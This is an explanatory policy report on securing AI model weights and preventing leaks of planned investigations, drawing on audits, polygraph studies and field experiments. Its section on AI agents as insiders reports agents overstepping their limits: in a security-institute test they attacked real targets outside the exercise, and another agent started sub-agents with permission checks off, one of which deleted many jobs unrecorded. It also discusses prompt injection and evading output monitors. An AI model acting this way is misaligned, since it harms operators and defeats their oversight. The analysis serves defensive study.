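Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights. RAND recommends giving them an interface that lets them run the model but not copy the weights. An incident in April 2026 shows the value of this separation. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, and could query it for about two weeks. Anthropic says that nobody reached the weights.

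Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who can copy the weights has a 0.1% chance per year of trying to steal them. The chance that at least one person tries in a given year is then about 39% if 500 people have that access and about 5% if 50 do.

If every copy also needs a second person's approval, and approvers always catch a false request, a thief needs a corrupt partner. The chance that two or more of the 50 are corrupt in the same year is about 0.1%. That figure is too optimistic because it assumes the 50 act independently. The Google intern who scanned Ding's badge for him may have thought it was a harmless favour, and an approver could see a friend's request the same way.

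Approvers also get bored. Anthropic found that employees who had to approve its coding agent's commands grew careless because almost none of the commands were malicious, and it thought that even a simple disguise would probably get a bad command past them. If approvers wave through half of all plausible requests, a lone thief among the 50 gets the weights in about 2.4% of years, roughly twenty times as often as in the optimistic case. A company could test its approvers by occasionally sending them false requests.

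#### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data restricts how fast anything can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. At ten megabits per second, for example, a terabyte would take more than nine days to leave. An employee who was warned of a search and tried to copy the weights the night before would get only a small part of them, and the attempt should set off an alarm. The limit does not stop someone from removing a drive from the data centre, so it has to be combined with physical security.

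A commercial model has to send out a great deal of data, which makes stolen weights easier to hide. A hypothetical service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would send customers about four terabytes of text daily. A thief who could disguise pieces of the weights as answers, in 1% of that traffic, would have a terabyte in 25 days.

Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether the answers leaving its systems came from a particular set of weights, so data disguised as answers should fail the check. Anthropic reports that the prototype runs on live traffic, and that a related system for signing the traffic has caught one rare, harmless fault. Catching that fault is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the system would perform against an expert trying to fool it.

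#### Encryption tied to approved machines

The company can encrypt the stored weights and keep the key separately. Before a server runs the model, its processor sends a signed statement of the server's hardware and software. If the statement matches an approved list, the key service releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that even the server's administrator can't read. A thief who copies the stored file gets only scrambled data.

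Encryption would change the effect of a warning more than the other controls would. A thief who has only an encrypted copy can hide it, duplicate it or carry it abroad, but still cannot run the model. Investigators would have less need to find every copy, though they would have to make sure nobody had leaked the key.

Nvidia has sold AI chips with this kind of protection since its H100 generation, but it is not yet reliable against a capable attacker with physical access. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to read secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. The attack could also undermine the signed statements on which Nvidia's system depends. It requires connecting a device to the server's memory, which a data-centre technician could do but most remote hackers could not.

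Weights are harder to protect during training than during everyday use, because researchers constantly inspect and change them across thousands of chips. Each exception made for the researchers' convenience adds another way to reach an unencrypted copy. Anthropic's list of ten controls does not include hardware encryption, although the company may use some form of it without saying so.

### The dispute over state-proof security

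Rosen thinks withstanding attacks by a state like China would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting what employees can access. These measures could slow research, and a company that adopts them alone may fall behind its competitors. People disagree about whether this level of security is realistic.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that keeping weights from a determined superpower is implausible. They think security should aim to stop terrorists and ideological insiders. Their wider strategy is for the great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. Such threats might restrain a government that has stolen a model, but probably not a terrorist group.

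The record of state hacking gives this view some support. RAND points out that a state that has built hacking tools can reuse them at little extra cost. National security experts told RAND that the public never learns about the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's safety policy, cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community.

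Advocates of SL5 emphasise the word "currently". The former Anthropic security employee who gave the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* believes the problem can be solved with enough work. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) argued for military-grade protection and said companies need to start before the threat is fully visible, because secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while AI models improve within months. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that companies should be required to do much more.

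In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, which is when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Much of the work went into testing how far isolation would reduce productivity, but the company gave no figure. It had put less effort into the matching physical security, so the prototypes, though real progress, are still a long way from SL5.

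The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Even if SL5 is possible in five years, it won't protect a model that a rival steals next year. The disagreement also depends on whether threats would restrain a government that has the weights. If they wouldn't, failing to stop a superpower from stealing the weights would do much more harm, and it makes sense to accept slower research to prevent the theft.

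#### How much should rest on enforcement

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, police action has a limited but important role. Nobody can search a superpower's data centres, so the response to a theft by such a state must rely mainly on sanctions, threats or sabotage. Police can reach terrorists and lone employees much more often, and surprise and leak prevention matter most in those cases.

The two kinds of thief can overlap. Kim Philby was an ideological insider who worked for a superpower, and an engineer who steals weights out of conviction might hand them to a foreign government within hours. Even the more modest goal is currently unmet, because Anthropic's protections do not cover employees who have persistent access to the relevant systems. A company could accept everything in *Superintelligence Strategy* and still need to do a lot more to protect against insiders.

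On the SL5 view, enforcement should eventually become a backstop for the few thefts that get past strong defences. It would have to do more during the years it takes to build those defences. Sealed cases and small teams are useful in that period, but they are no substitute for that work.

Prevention has a large advantage whichever side is right. In the earlier invented example, even a small, fast team recovered the only stolen copy in at most 27% of cases. A control that stops 30% of thefts would keep more copies out of circulation, whether or not anyone leaks. Enforcement can still lead to an arrest, and the prospect of arrest may deter the next thief. But if a government can fund only one improvement, better control of who can copy the weights seems likely to do more than better secrecy about searches.

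### AI agents as insiders

AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, increasingly have the same access to files and systems as employees. Some researchers argued in 2026 that government agencies should treat these agents as insiders. An agent that has privileged access and can act against its organisation's wishes can leak, steal or sabotage much as a corrupt official can. Yet the US government's insider-threat policy of 2012 defines an insider as a person, and the rules that follow from it are written on that assumption.

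An AI agent that manages a prosecutor's calendar could see the date of a search and reveal it without any wish to help the suspect. It might include the date in a summary that goes to too many people. Someone could also hide an instruction in a document the agent reads, telling it to forward whatever it knows. More worryingly, the agent might disclose the date because its training gave it aims its operators didn't intend.

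No public case shows an AI agent warning the target of an investigation. There is better evidence that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using several models with internet access. In ten runs, agents acted against real targets outside the exercise. The testers had removed the models' normal safeguards, so the rate is a poor guide to how often an office assistant would do this, and none of the agents was keeping a secret. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that an agent will stay within its task.

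Another incident shows how hard such behaviour can be to investigate. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm this because it has no record of what the agents did. If an agent like this had sent out a date instead of deleting jobs, staff might have noticed nothing.

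AI agents differ from human insiders in several ways. Higher pay won't make an AI agent more honest, and a prison sentence won't deter it. But it has no old friends to warn, and an agency can test it thousands of times before using it, record everything it does and limit it to the files for one task, which the agency can't do with a police officer.

Agents can also fail together, which people rarely do. If forty officials on a case use assistants built on the same model, a hidden instruction that works on one will probably work on the rest. The exposure calculation, which treats each person as a separate small risk, would then badly underestimate the danger.

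Monitoring can reduce this risk, but companies still apply it unevenly. At Anthropic in mid-2026, one automated monitor reviewed 25% of the consequential actions taken by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. The company aims, in its roadmap, to have much fuller records by January 2027, with AI searching them for worrying behaviour by both human and AI insiders. A monitor that covers everything would have access to information about every investigation, so an agency that copied this approach would need to block the monitor's access to sealed cases or protect the monitor as carefully as the case files.

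## Measures against leakage and what audits and experiments show about them

Technical limits on copying reduce what a thief can do with a warning, but investigators still need to stop warnings from getting out. They mostly do this by telling fewer people, screening the people they tell and punishing anyone who talks. Nobody has run an experiment on leaks of planned raids, so the best evidence comes from audits of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and from studies of pollution auditors in India and customs inspectors in Madagascar.

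### Telling fewer people, and telling them later

Investigators can combine compartmentation with late briefing, so that each person learns only their own part of the plan, and only when they need it. They might ask an engineer for six months of server logs for twenty employees, so that the request doesn't reveal which of them is the suspect. They might tell officers the address only on the morning of the search. Both measures reduce exposure to leaks and take little effort to set up.

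The evidence that measures against leakage work comes mainly from operations that succeeded. In the seizure of centrifuge parts from the BBC China, for example, officials in Italy learned of the plan only once the ship was at sea. Similar operations may have leaked without anyone hearing about them.

Neither measure helps if people can find out about an inquiry without a briefing, as John Beliveau did from the Navy's database. An AI company therefore has to restrict access to an inquiry's tickets, calendar entries and shared folders to the inquiry team.

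Withholding information from people also causes mistakes. An engineer who doesn't know why some logs matter may let the system delete them on schedule, and officers who are given an address at dawn have little time to find out that the building has a second exit.

### Vetted units

A vetted unit is a police team whose members a partner agency has screened so that the agency can share secrets with them. The DEA has supported such teams abroad since the 1990s. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Headquarters-Based Oversight* (2021), the DEA's main programme covered 15 countries between 2017 and 2019. Candidates had to pass a drug test, a polygraph, a human-rights check, and background checks by their own country and the United States. They then trained for five weeks at the DEA's academy in Virginia.

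Iván Reyes Arzate, who leaked to traffickers, led the Mexican unit from 2008 to 2016 despite this screening. The DEA's office in Mexico worked with the Mexican police to remove him, but didn't tell the headquarters section that ran the programme until April 2018, a delay of 18 months by the auditors' count. The DEA then did no risk assessment and didn't try to find out why its vetting had missed his connections, so it never learned whether the polygraph, the background check or the long gap between checks was at fault.

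The DEA had also begun polygraphing members every three years instead of every two because of cost and logistics, although it acknowledged that the longer gap could let corruption go unnoticed. When the auditors asked for every serious incident over three years, the foreign offices listed nine, and the auditors found eight more reports that the offices had left out. Headquarters learned of an intelligence leak from an October 2016 operation about eight months late.

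Labels such as "vetted" and "trusted" can mislead. DEA offices used "vetted units" in Pakistan, Colombia, Benin, Mozambique and Ecuador that headquarters didn't count as part of either of its formal programmes. In Haiti, the DEA signed a funding agreement for a "trusted police unit" knowing that its commander had once failed a polygraph. An American prosecutor who hears that a foreign partner is "vetted" should ask who vetted it and when.

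No one knows whether vetted units leak less than ordinary police. The DEA credited its Colombian unit with 79 extraditions in 2017, which suggests that sharing secrets with it was worthwhile. But the DEA's foreign offices failed to submit over 40% of the required twice-yearly reports, and only six of 16 inspection reports gave totals for arrests, seizures or extraditions. Even complete totals would have to be compared with figures for unvetted police. Vetted units also receive the most valuable secrets, so one corrupt commander can do more damage than a corrupt officer elsewhere.

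DEA (2021) accepted all ten of the auditors' recommendations and announced a review of its foreign operations. DEA (2023) published the outside reviewers' report, which took nearly two years and cost at least $1.4 million. Goodman (2023) wrote for the Associated Press that the report barely mentioned the recent corruption scandals and that critics found its recommendations too vague.

The United States would probably need a vetted team of computer-crime investigators to pursue stolen weights, and a drug squad would be poorly suited to the work. Recruiting, checking and training such a team takes months, so it has to exist before the theft.

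### Polygraph screening

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and heart activity during questioning, and an examiner infers from the changes whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies, to illustrate the difficulty of screening. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would have a more suspicious reading than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The examiner can set the test either to catch most spies or to accuse few loyal employees.

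| Result | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The first four rows are the Council's. They add up correctly and fit the stated accuracy. If the readings of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a test this accurate that catches 80% of spies should wrongly fail about 17% of loyal employees, and the table has 16%. The strict setting classifies 99.5% of people correctly, which is lower than the 99.9% achieved by declaring everyone loyal without any test.

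Real screening is almost certainly less accurate than this. The Council found 57 studies good enough to use, and all of them tested people about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. It is much easier to test someone on "did you take the file home yesterday?" than on whether they have ever disclosed a secret. Trained spies may also be able to control their reactions. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while spying for Moscow. The Council concluded that the test wasn't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees.

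The test is more useful where corruption is common. If 10 of 100 candidates for a vetted unit are corrupt and the test performs as it does at the sensitive setting, about 22 candidates fail, eight of them corrupt. The share of corrupt officers among those who pass drops from 10% to under 3%. About 14 honest officers miss a posting, which is a real harm but much smaller than losing a career. At an AI company where perhaps one employee in a thousand would leak, nearly everyone who failed would be innocent.

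Polygraphs can also deter people or prompt them to confess, as long as they believe the test works. The Council thought this benefit was probably real, but warned that officials who trust the test too much may relax other precautions.

An agency also has to act on polygraph results. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Polygraphs* (2024) reviewed 1,507 tests of foreign officials and found six unit members who had not passed a test or were overdue for one. One had shown signs of deception when asked about infiltrating the unit, but the DEA's database listed the result as a pass, and the officer stayed for more than two years. The three overdue members all failed when the DEA tested them. In the United States, the agency had hired 113 people who passed the test but made potentially disqualifying admissions during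 it, some about mishandling classified information. Six of the audit's 12 recommendations were still open at the end of August 2025, according to the Inspector General's office.

Congress told the Energy Department to revamp its own polygraph screening in light of the 2003 study. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still described it as an open question whether the department should continue the tests at all.

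Private companies have much less freedom to use polygraphs than government agencies, which are exempt from the law restricting workplace tests. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) reports that before Congress passed the restrictions, an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered because they had wrongly failed a test. A private employer investigating a theft may ask a suspected employee to take one, but must give written notice at least 48 hours ahead, which would warn the suspect well before the test.

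### Checking who opened the file

A case database can record every search so that a reviewer can ask why someone looked up a suspect, but the record is of little use if nobody reads it. Robert Hanssen repeatedly searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address to see whether he was under suspicion. The system recorded his searches, but nobody noticed them until investigators had identified him as a spy.

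Random checks catch persistent leakers slowly. If a reviewer examines 2% of searches, someone who makes one improper search a month has about a 38% chance of having at least one reviewed within two years. An automatic alert whenever somebody outside the team searches for a sensitive name could catch the first improper search. But the system needs a list of sensitive names, and whoever maintains that list knows every suspect. The alerts should therefore go to a small group outside the department running the investigation.

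This measure would have worked best against Beliveau, who had no reason to read the reports. It would have done little about Charles McGonigal or Reyes Arzate, whose jobs let them open the files. Staff who know about the alerts may also avoid legitimate searches that would have linked two cases.

### Individually marked documents

To trace a leak, an agency can give each recipient a slightly different version of a document. Varying the wording in six places, with two options for each, produces 64 versions, enough for a team of 40. If a copy turns up on a suspect's laptop, its combination of wordings identifies whose copy it was.

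However, marks in the wording can identify a leaker only if the leaker copied the text and investigators obtain the copy. Such marks would not have caught McGonigal or Natalie Mottram, who passed on warnings by word of mouth. Anyone can now remove most of these marks by asking an AI model to rewrite the document. Colleagues can also spoil the trap by accident. In 2008 Tesla reportedly sent staff individually altered emails to find a leaker, but its general counsel forwarded one version to everybody.

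Changing a fact works for spoken leaks too. British police caught Mottram by giving her a false report, and investigators could give two groups different dates for a search. However, honest staff might act on the false date. Prosecutors may also have to explain the conflicting documents to a defence lawyer later, so they should keep a record of every version and the reason for it.

### Sealed filings and orders forbidding disclosure

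Sealed charges, and the nondisclosure orders that stop phone and cloud companies from alerting a customer, keep an investigation secret only if nobody who handles the papers reveals it. In 2018 prosecutors in Virginia accidentally revealed sealed charges against Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, by leaving his name in a filing about somebody else.

Neither measure keeps out hackers. In August 2025 the federal judiciary acknowledged sophisticated attacks on its electronic filing system, which carries sealed indictments and arrest warrants. The Defender Services Office (2025), the judiciary's office for public defenders, relayed fears that the hackers had learned informants' identities. Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* linked the breach to weaknesses from an attack disclosed in early 2021, so the courts had more than four years to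 fix them.

Some courts responded by accepting sealed documents only on paper, while the Eastern District of New York began building a separate online system, according to ABA Journal's *After PACER hack, judiciary takes 'special measures' and 'technical steps'*. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025) reported that more than 20 federal courts had blocked all electronic viewing of sealed documents by late September. Mayer Brown's *'More Rules and Hurdles'* (2025) warns that the new rules can make litigation more expensive, because lawyers must deliver sealed documents to each other by private arrangement or by hand.

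Keeping files on paper should help a good deal against a foreign intelligence service. It does less against a corrupt clerk, and may make one harder to catch, because opening a folder leaves no record.

Companies can also challenge nondisclosure orders, which takes time. In 2023 Twitter objected to a nondisclosure order that came with a search warrant for Donald Trump's account. It handed over the records three days late, and a judge fined it $350,000. Companies need some way to contest these orders, but in a case involving stolen weights they should have to preserve the data immediately and argue afterwards.

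### Making tip-offs a crime

The US offence covers only people who meant to prevent a search or seizure. British law is broader for some financial investigations. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a person who knows or suspects that an investigation is under way can face up to five years in prison for a disclosure likely to prejudice it. Someone who didn't realise the disclosure could do harm has a defence. A similar law for weight theft would make it easier to prosecute an official like McGonigal, who may only have been boasting.

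Longer sentences probably matter less than catching more leakers. If the authorities catch one leaker in 20, a five-year sentence averages three months per leak. Starting the limitation period when investigators discover a leak would help in cases like McGonigal's, which came to light years later, but it would also mean trying people after memories have faded.

A broad offence could also frighten people who have good reasons to talk. The law should explicitly protect a suspect who consults a lawyer and an employee who tells an outside authority that they think the company is framing a colleague.

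### Acting at every site at once

If police search one site first, people there can warn the others. The Las Vegas restaurants benefited from an inspector's visit next door within about an hour. Searching every site at the same time removes the gap between searches and also limits the damage if one suspect has several helpers.

The method can work on a large scale. In June 2021 police in 16 countries arrested more than 800 users of Anom, an encrypted phone service that the FBI secretly ran. About 9,000 officers took part. Telling that many people even one day ahead creates about 300 person-months of exposure, which is more than if 40 people knew for six months, though most of the officers presumably knew only which address to go to.

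The date for acting against all the sites together depends on the slowest one. A cloud company can freeze an account within minutes of receiving an order, but a request to a foreign government may take months. If the thief has a 5% chance each month of passing the weights on, there is about a 19% chance that the file will spread during a four-month wait for one country's approval. It may be better to go ahead without that country if the site there is unlikely to hold the only other copy.

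### Rewards and independent checks

A reward could persuade someone who knows about a leak to report it sooner. The Albanian official whom McGonigal warned took five years to do so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, but a leak usually produces no large fine to share, so the government would have to pay from its own budget. Rewards also tempt people to invent or provoke leaks, a version of the framing problem in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Paying only when there is independent evidence reduces that risk but also discourages people who heard only a single remark from reporting it.

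#### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest experimental evidence concerns honest reporting by inspectors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who risked losing business if they reported high readings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, conducted with the state regulator, that tested an alternative to this arrangement with 473 factories.

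The researchers made four changes for about half of the factories, chosen at random. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (the other factories paid about 24,000 on average). Staff from independent engineering colleges then made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the fund paid more to auditors whose readings had matched the repeat measurements.

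Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules made such false reports about 80% less common. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. The regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

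Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as one package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat visits or higher pay. They suspect that the changes depend on each other, since a factory could easily bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked. The changes made the reports more honest even though factories in both groups knew their audit dates in advance.

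The findings apply fairly well to end-use checks on AI chips, because an export officer reports something a second officer can verify, such as whether a server is in the warehouse and turns on. The Commerce Department could assign officers at random and send a second team to recheck a fifth of the sites unannounced, if the host country agrees. The findings also apply to security assessments of AI companies, where the company often chooses and pays its assessor.

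They apply much less well to police leaks. A second engineer can check a factory's smoke by measuring it again, but there is no similar way to check whether an officer made a phone call. The nearest equivalent is to create a fictitious case and see whether its supposed target receives a warning. Random assignment may keep a case away from an officer who knows the suspect, but an officer who isn't on the case can still hear about it from a colleague and leak it.

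#### Customs inspectors in Madagascar

Insiders can defeat a control that relies on random assignment, as a study of customs at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, shows. A computer there was supposed to assign import declarations to inspectors at random. In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) searched the records for customs brokers who got the same inspector more often than chance would explain, and found that 10% of declarations had gone to inspectors in breach of the rule. These shipments carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and reported less fraud. The researchers did not see bribes directly, but they think brokers were paying IT staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted.

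The customs service then had an outside organisation assign the inspectors, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared. Within months, IT staff got round this by withholding 7.2% of the declarations from the organisation. The researchers discovered this by comparing the full list of declarations with the list the organisation had received.

Pay and rewards had not prevented any of this. The inspectors earned about 21 times the country's GDP per person and kept 5% to 20% of the fines they issued. The scheme gave the most corrupt inspectors the most valuable shipments, so they brought in more tax per declaration than their colleagues, and a bonus for results would have rewarded them. In a separate randomised trial in the same customs service, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that better information helped reduce fraud but corruption seemed to weaken the effect.

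An export-control agency that assigns its checks at random would need to protect the computer staff who run the draw. It would also need to compare the list of sites entered in the draw with the complete list. The same comparison would be useful at an AI company, where someone could leave a friend's account out of the security team's monitoring.

### What secrecy costs

#### Weaker coordination

Agencies that hide cases from each other can miss connections between cases. In August 2001, an FBI criminal investigator in New York wanted to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who helped hijack a plane two weeks later. FBI headquarters refused because it believed the rules separating intelligence from criminal work didn't allow him to take part. The 9/11 Commission concluded that headquarters had misunderstood those rules. Agencies shared much more after the attacks, and in 2010 Chelsea Manning,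 a junior army analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a widely accessible network.

American police partly solve this problem by entering the time and place of a planned raid into a shared system, which alerts them if another agency has planned something nearby. Agencies with a conflict can then talk directly, while most others learn nothing about the raid. A similar system could also tell investigators that another agency is interested in the same suspect without naming the suspect to everyone. It would attract hackers, so it should hold as little detail as possible and delete entries soon after each operation.

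#### Hidden misconduct

Officials can use secrecy to protect themselves. In *Management Advisory Memorandum*, Horowitz (2024), then the Justice Department's inspector general, warned that the DEA had been slow to report possible human-rights violations by foreign police. The auditors came across the problem while examining the agency's polygraph programme. Court Watch, a news site that covers court filings, found no uniform procedure for reviewing whether the new paper filings should stay sealed.

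Measures against leaks can also deter whistleblowers. An employee who opens a file to check whether managers are covering something up leaves entries in a search log much like Beliveau's. Marked documents can identify someone who leaks to a journalist as easily as someone who leaks to a criminal.

The risk that publicity would ruin a live case justifies delaying disclosure, but not leaving out an independent inspector. At the invented leak rate of 0.5% per person a month, adding three inspectors to a team of 40 for six months lowers the chance of keeping the secret only slightly, from about 30% to 27%. Sealing orders can expire unless a judge renews them, and staff can have a protected route to an inspector or a legislative committee with the right clearance. The inspectors must be able to read the search logs, and the managers they are investigating must not be able to see who contacted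 them.

#### Screening by nationality

Some security officials favour keeping citizens of rival states away from sensitive cases and model weights. Their best argument is that a state such as China can threaten an employee's relatives at home and legally require its citizens to help its intelligence services. The risk is real, but nationality is a crude measure of it, since McGonigal, Beliveau, Cameron Ortis and Mottram were all citizens of the countries they worked for.

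Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 600 citizens and 400 foreign nationals, and that the chance of leaking is one in 1,000 for a citizen and two in 1,000 for a foreign national. Excluding the foreign nationals would remove 57% of the expected leaks. Limiting access to 50 people, chosen without regard to nationality, would remove 95% and exclude nobody from the company's other work.

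Suspicion based on origin has also seriously harmed people wrongly suspected of spying. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, spent nine months in solitary confinement after investigators suspected him of spying for China. Prosecutors dropped 58 of the 59 charges, and the judge apologised to him. Polygraphs could make this problem worse. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react in ways that look like lying.

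Excluding foreign employees can also deprive a company of much of its talent. When the Commerce Department barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its strongest models in June 2026, it exempted them for one of the models within two weeks. It is fairer to ask all employees about undisclosed foreign business, debts and pressure on relatives. Those questions would have been relevant to both Linwei Ding and McGonigal, who hid foreign dealings from their employers. The questions still burden people with family abroad more than others, so a company should offer help to employees who report pressure and let people appeal if they are excluded.

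### What a company can do alone

| Measure | An AI company alone | With a government |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmentation and late briefing | Restrict inquiry files, tickets and calendars | Apply the same limits in agencies and courts |
| Screening | Ordinary background checks; questions about outside business | Security clearances, routine polygraphs, vetted foreign police |
| Search logs and marked documents | Use both in its own systems | Use both in police and court systems |
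| Secrecy orders | Confidentiality agreements with staff and consultants | Sealed filings; orders that bind cloud and phone companies |
| Penalties | Dismissal, loss of unvested shares, lawsuits | Criminal charges for tip-offs |
| Simultaneous action | Cut off all of a suspect's accounts at an agreed hour | Searches, arrests and seizures abroad |
| Rewards | Bonuses and an outside hotline | Public rewards, immunity from prosecution |

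A company could restrict its inquiry files and start reviewing searches within weeks, without a new law. Its confidentiality agreements should not stop staff from reporting wrongdoing to a regulator. The government can vet company staff where both sides agree, as in the partnerships the White House ordered in June 2026.

The company and the FBI can't inspect each other's search logs without permission, so if a suspect disappears, each may blame the other. Before any theft, they could agree to each keep a dated list of who learned what, and to have an independent inspector compare the lists if a case goes wrong. Because the lists would name the suspect and everyone who knows about the case, each side would have to guard its own as closely as the plans for the search.
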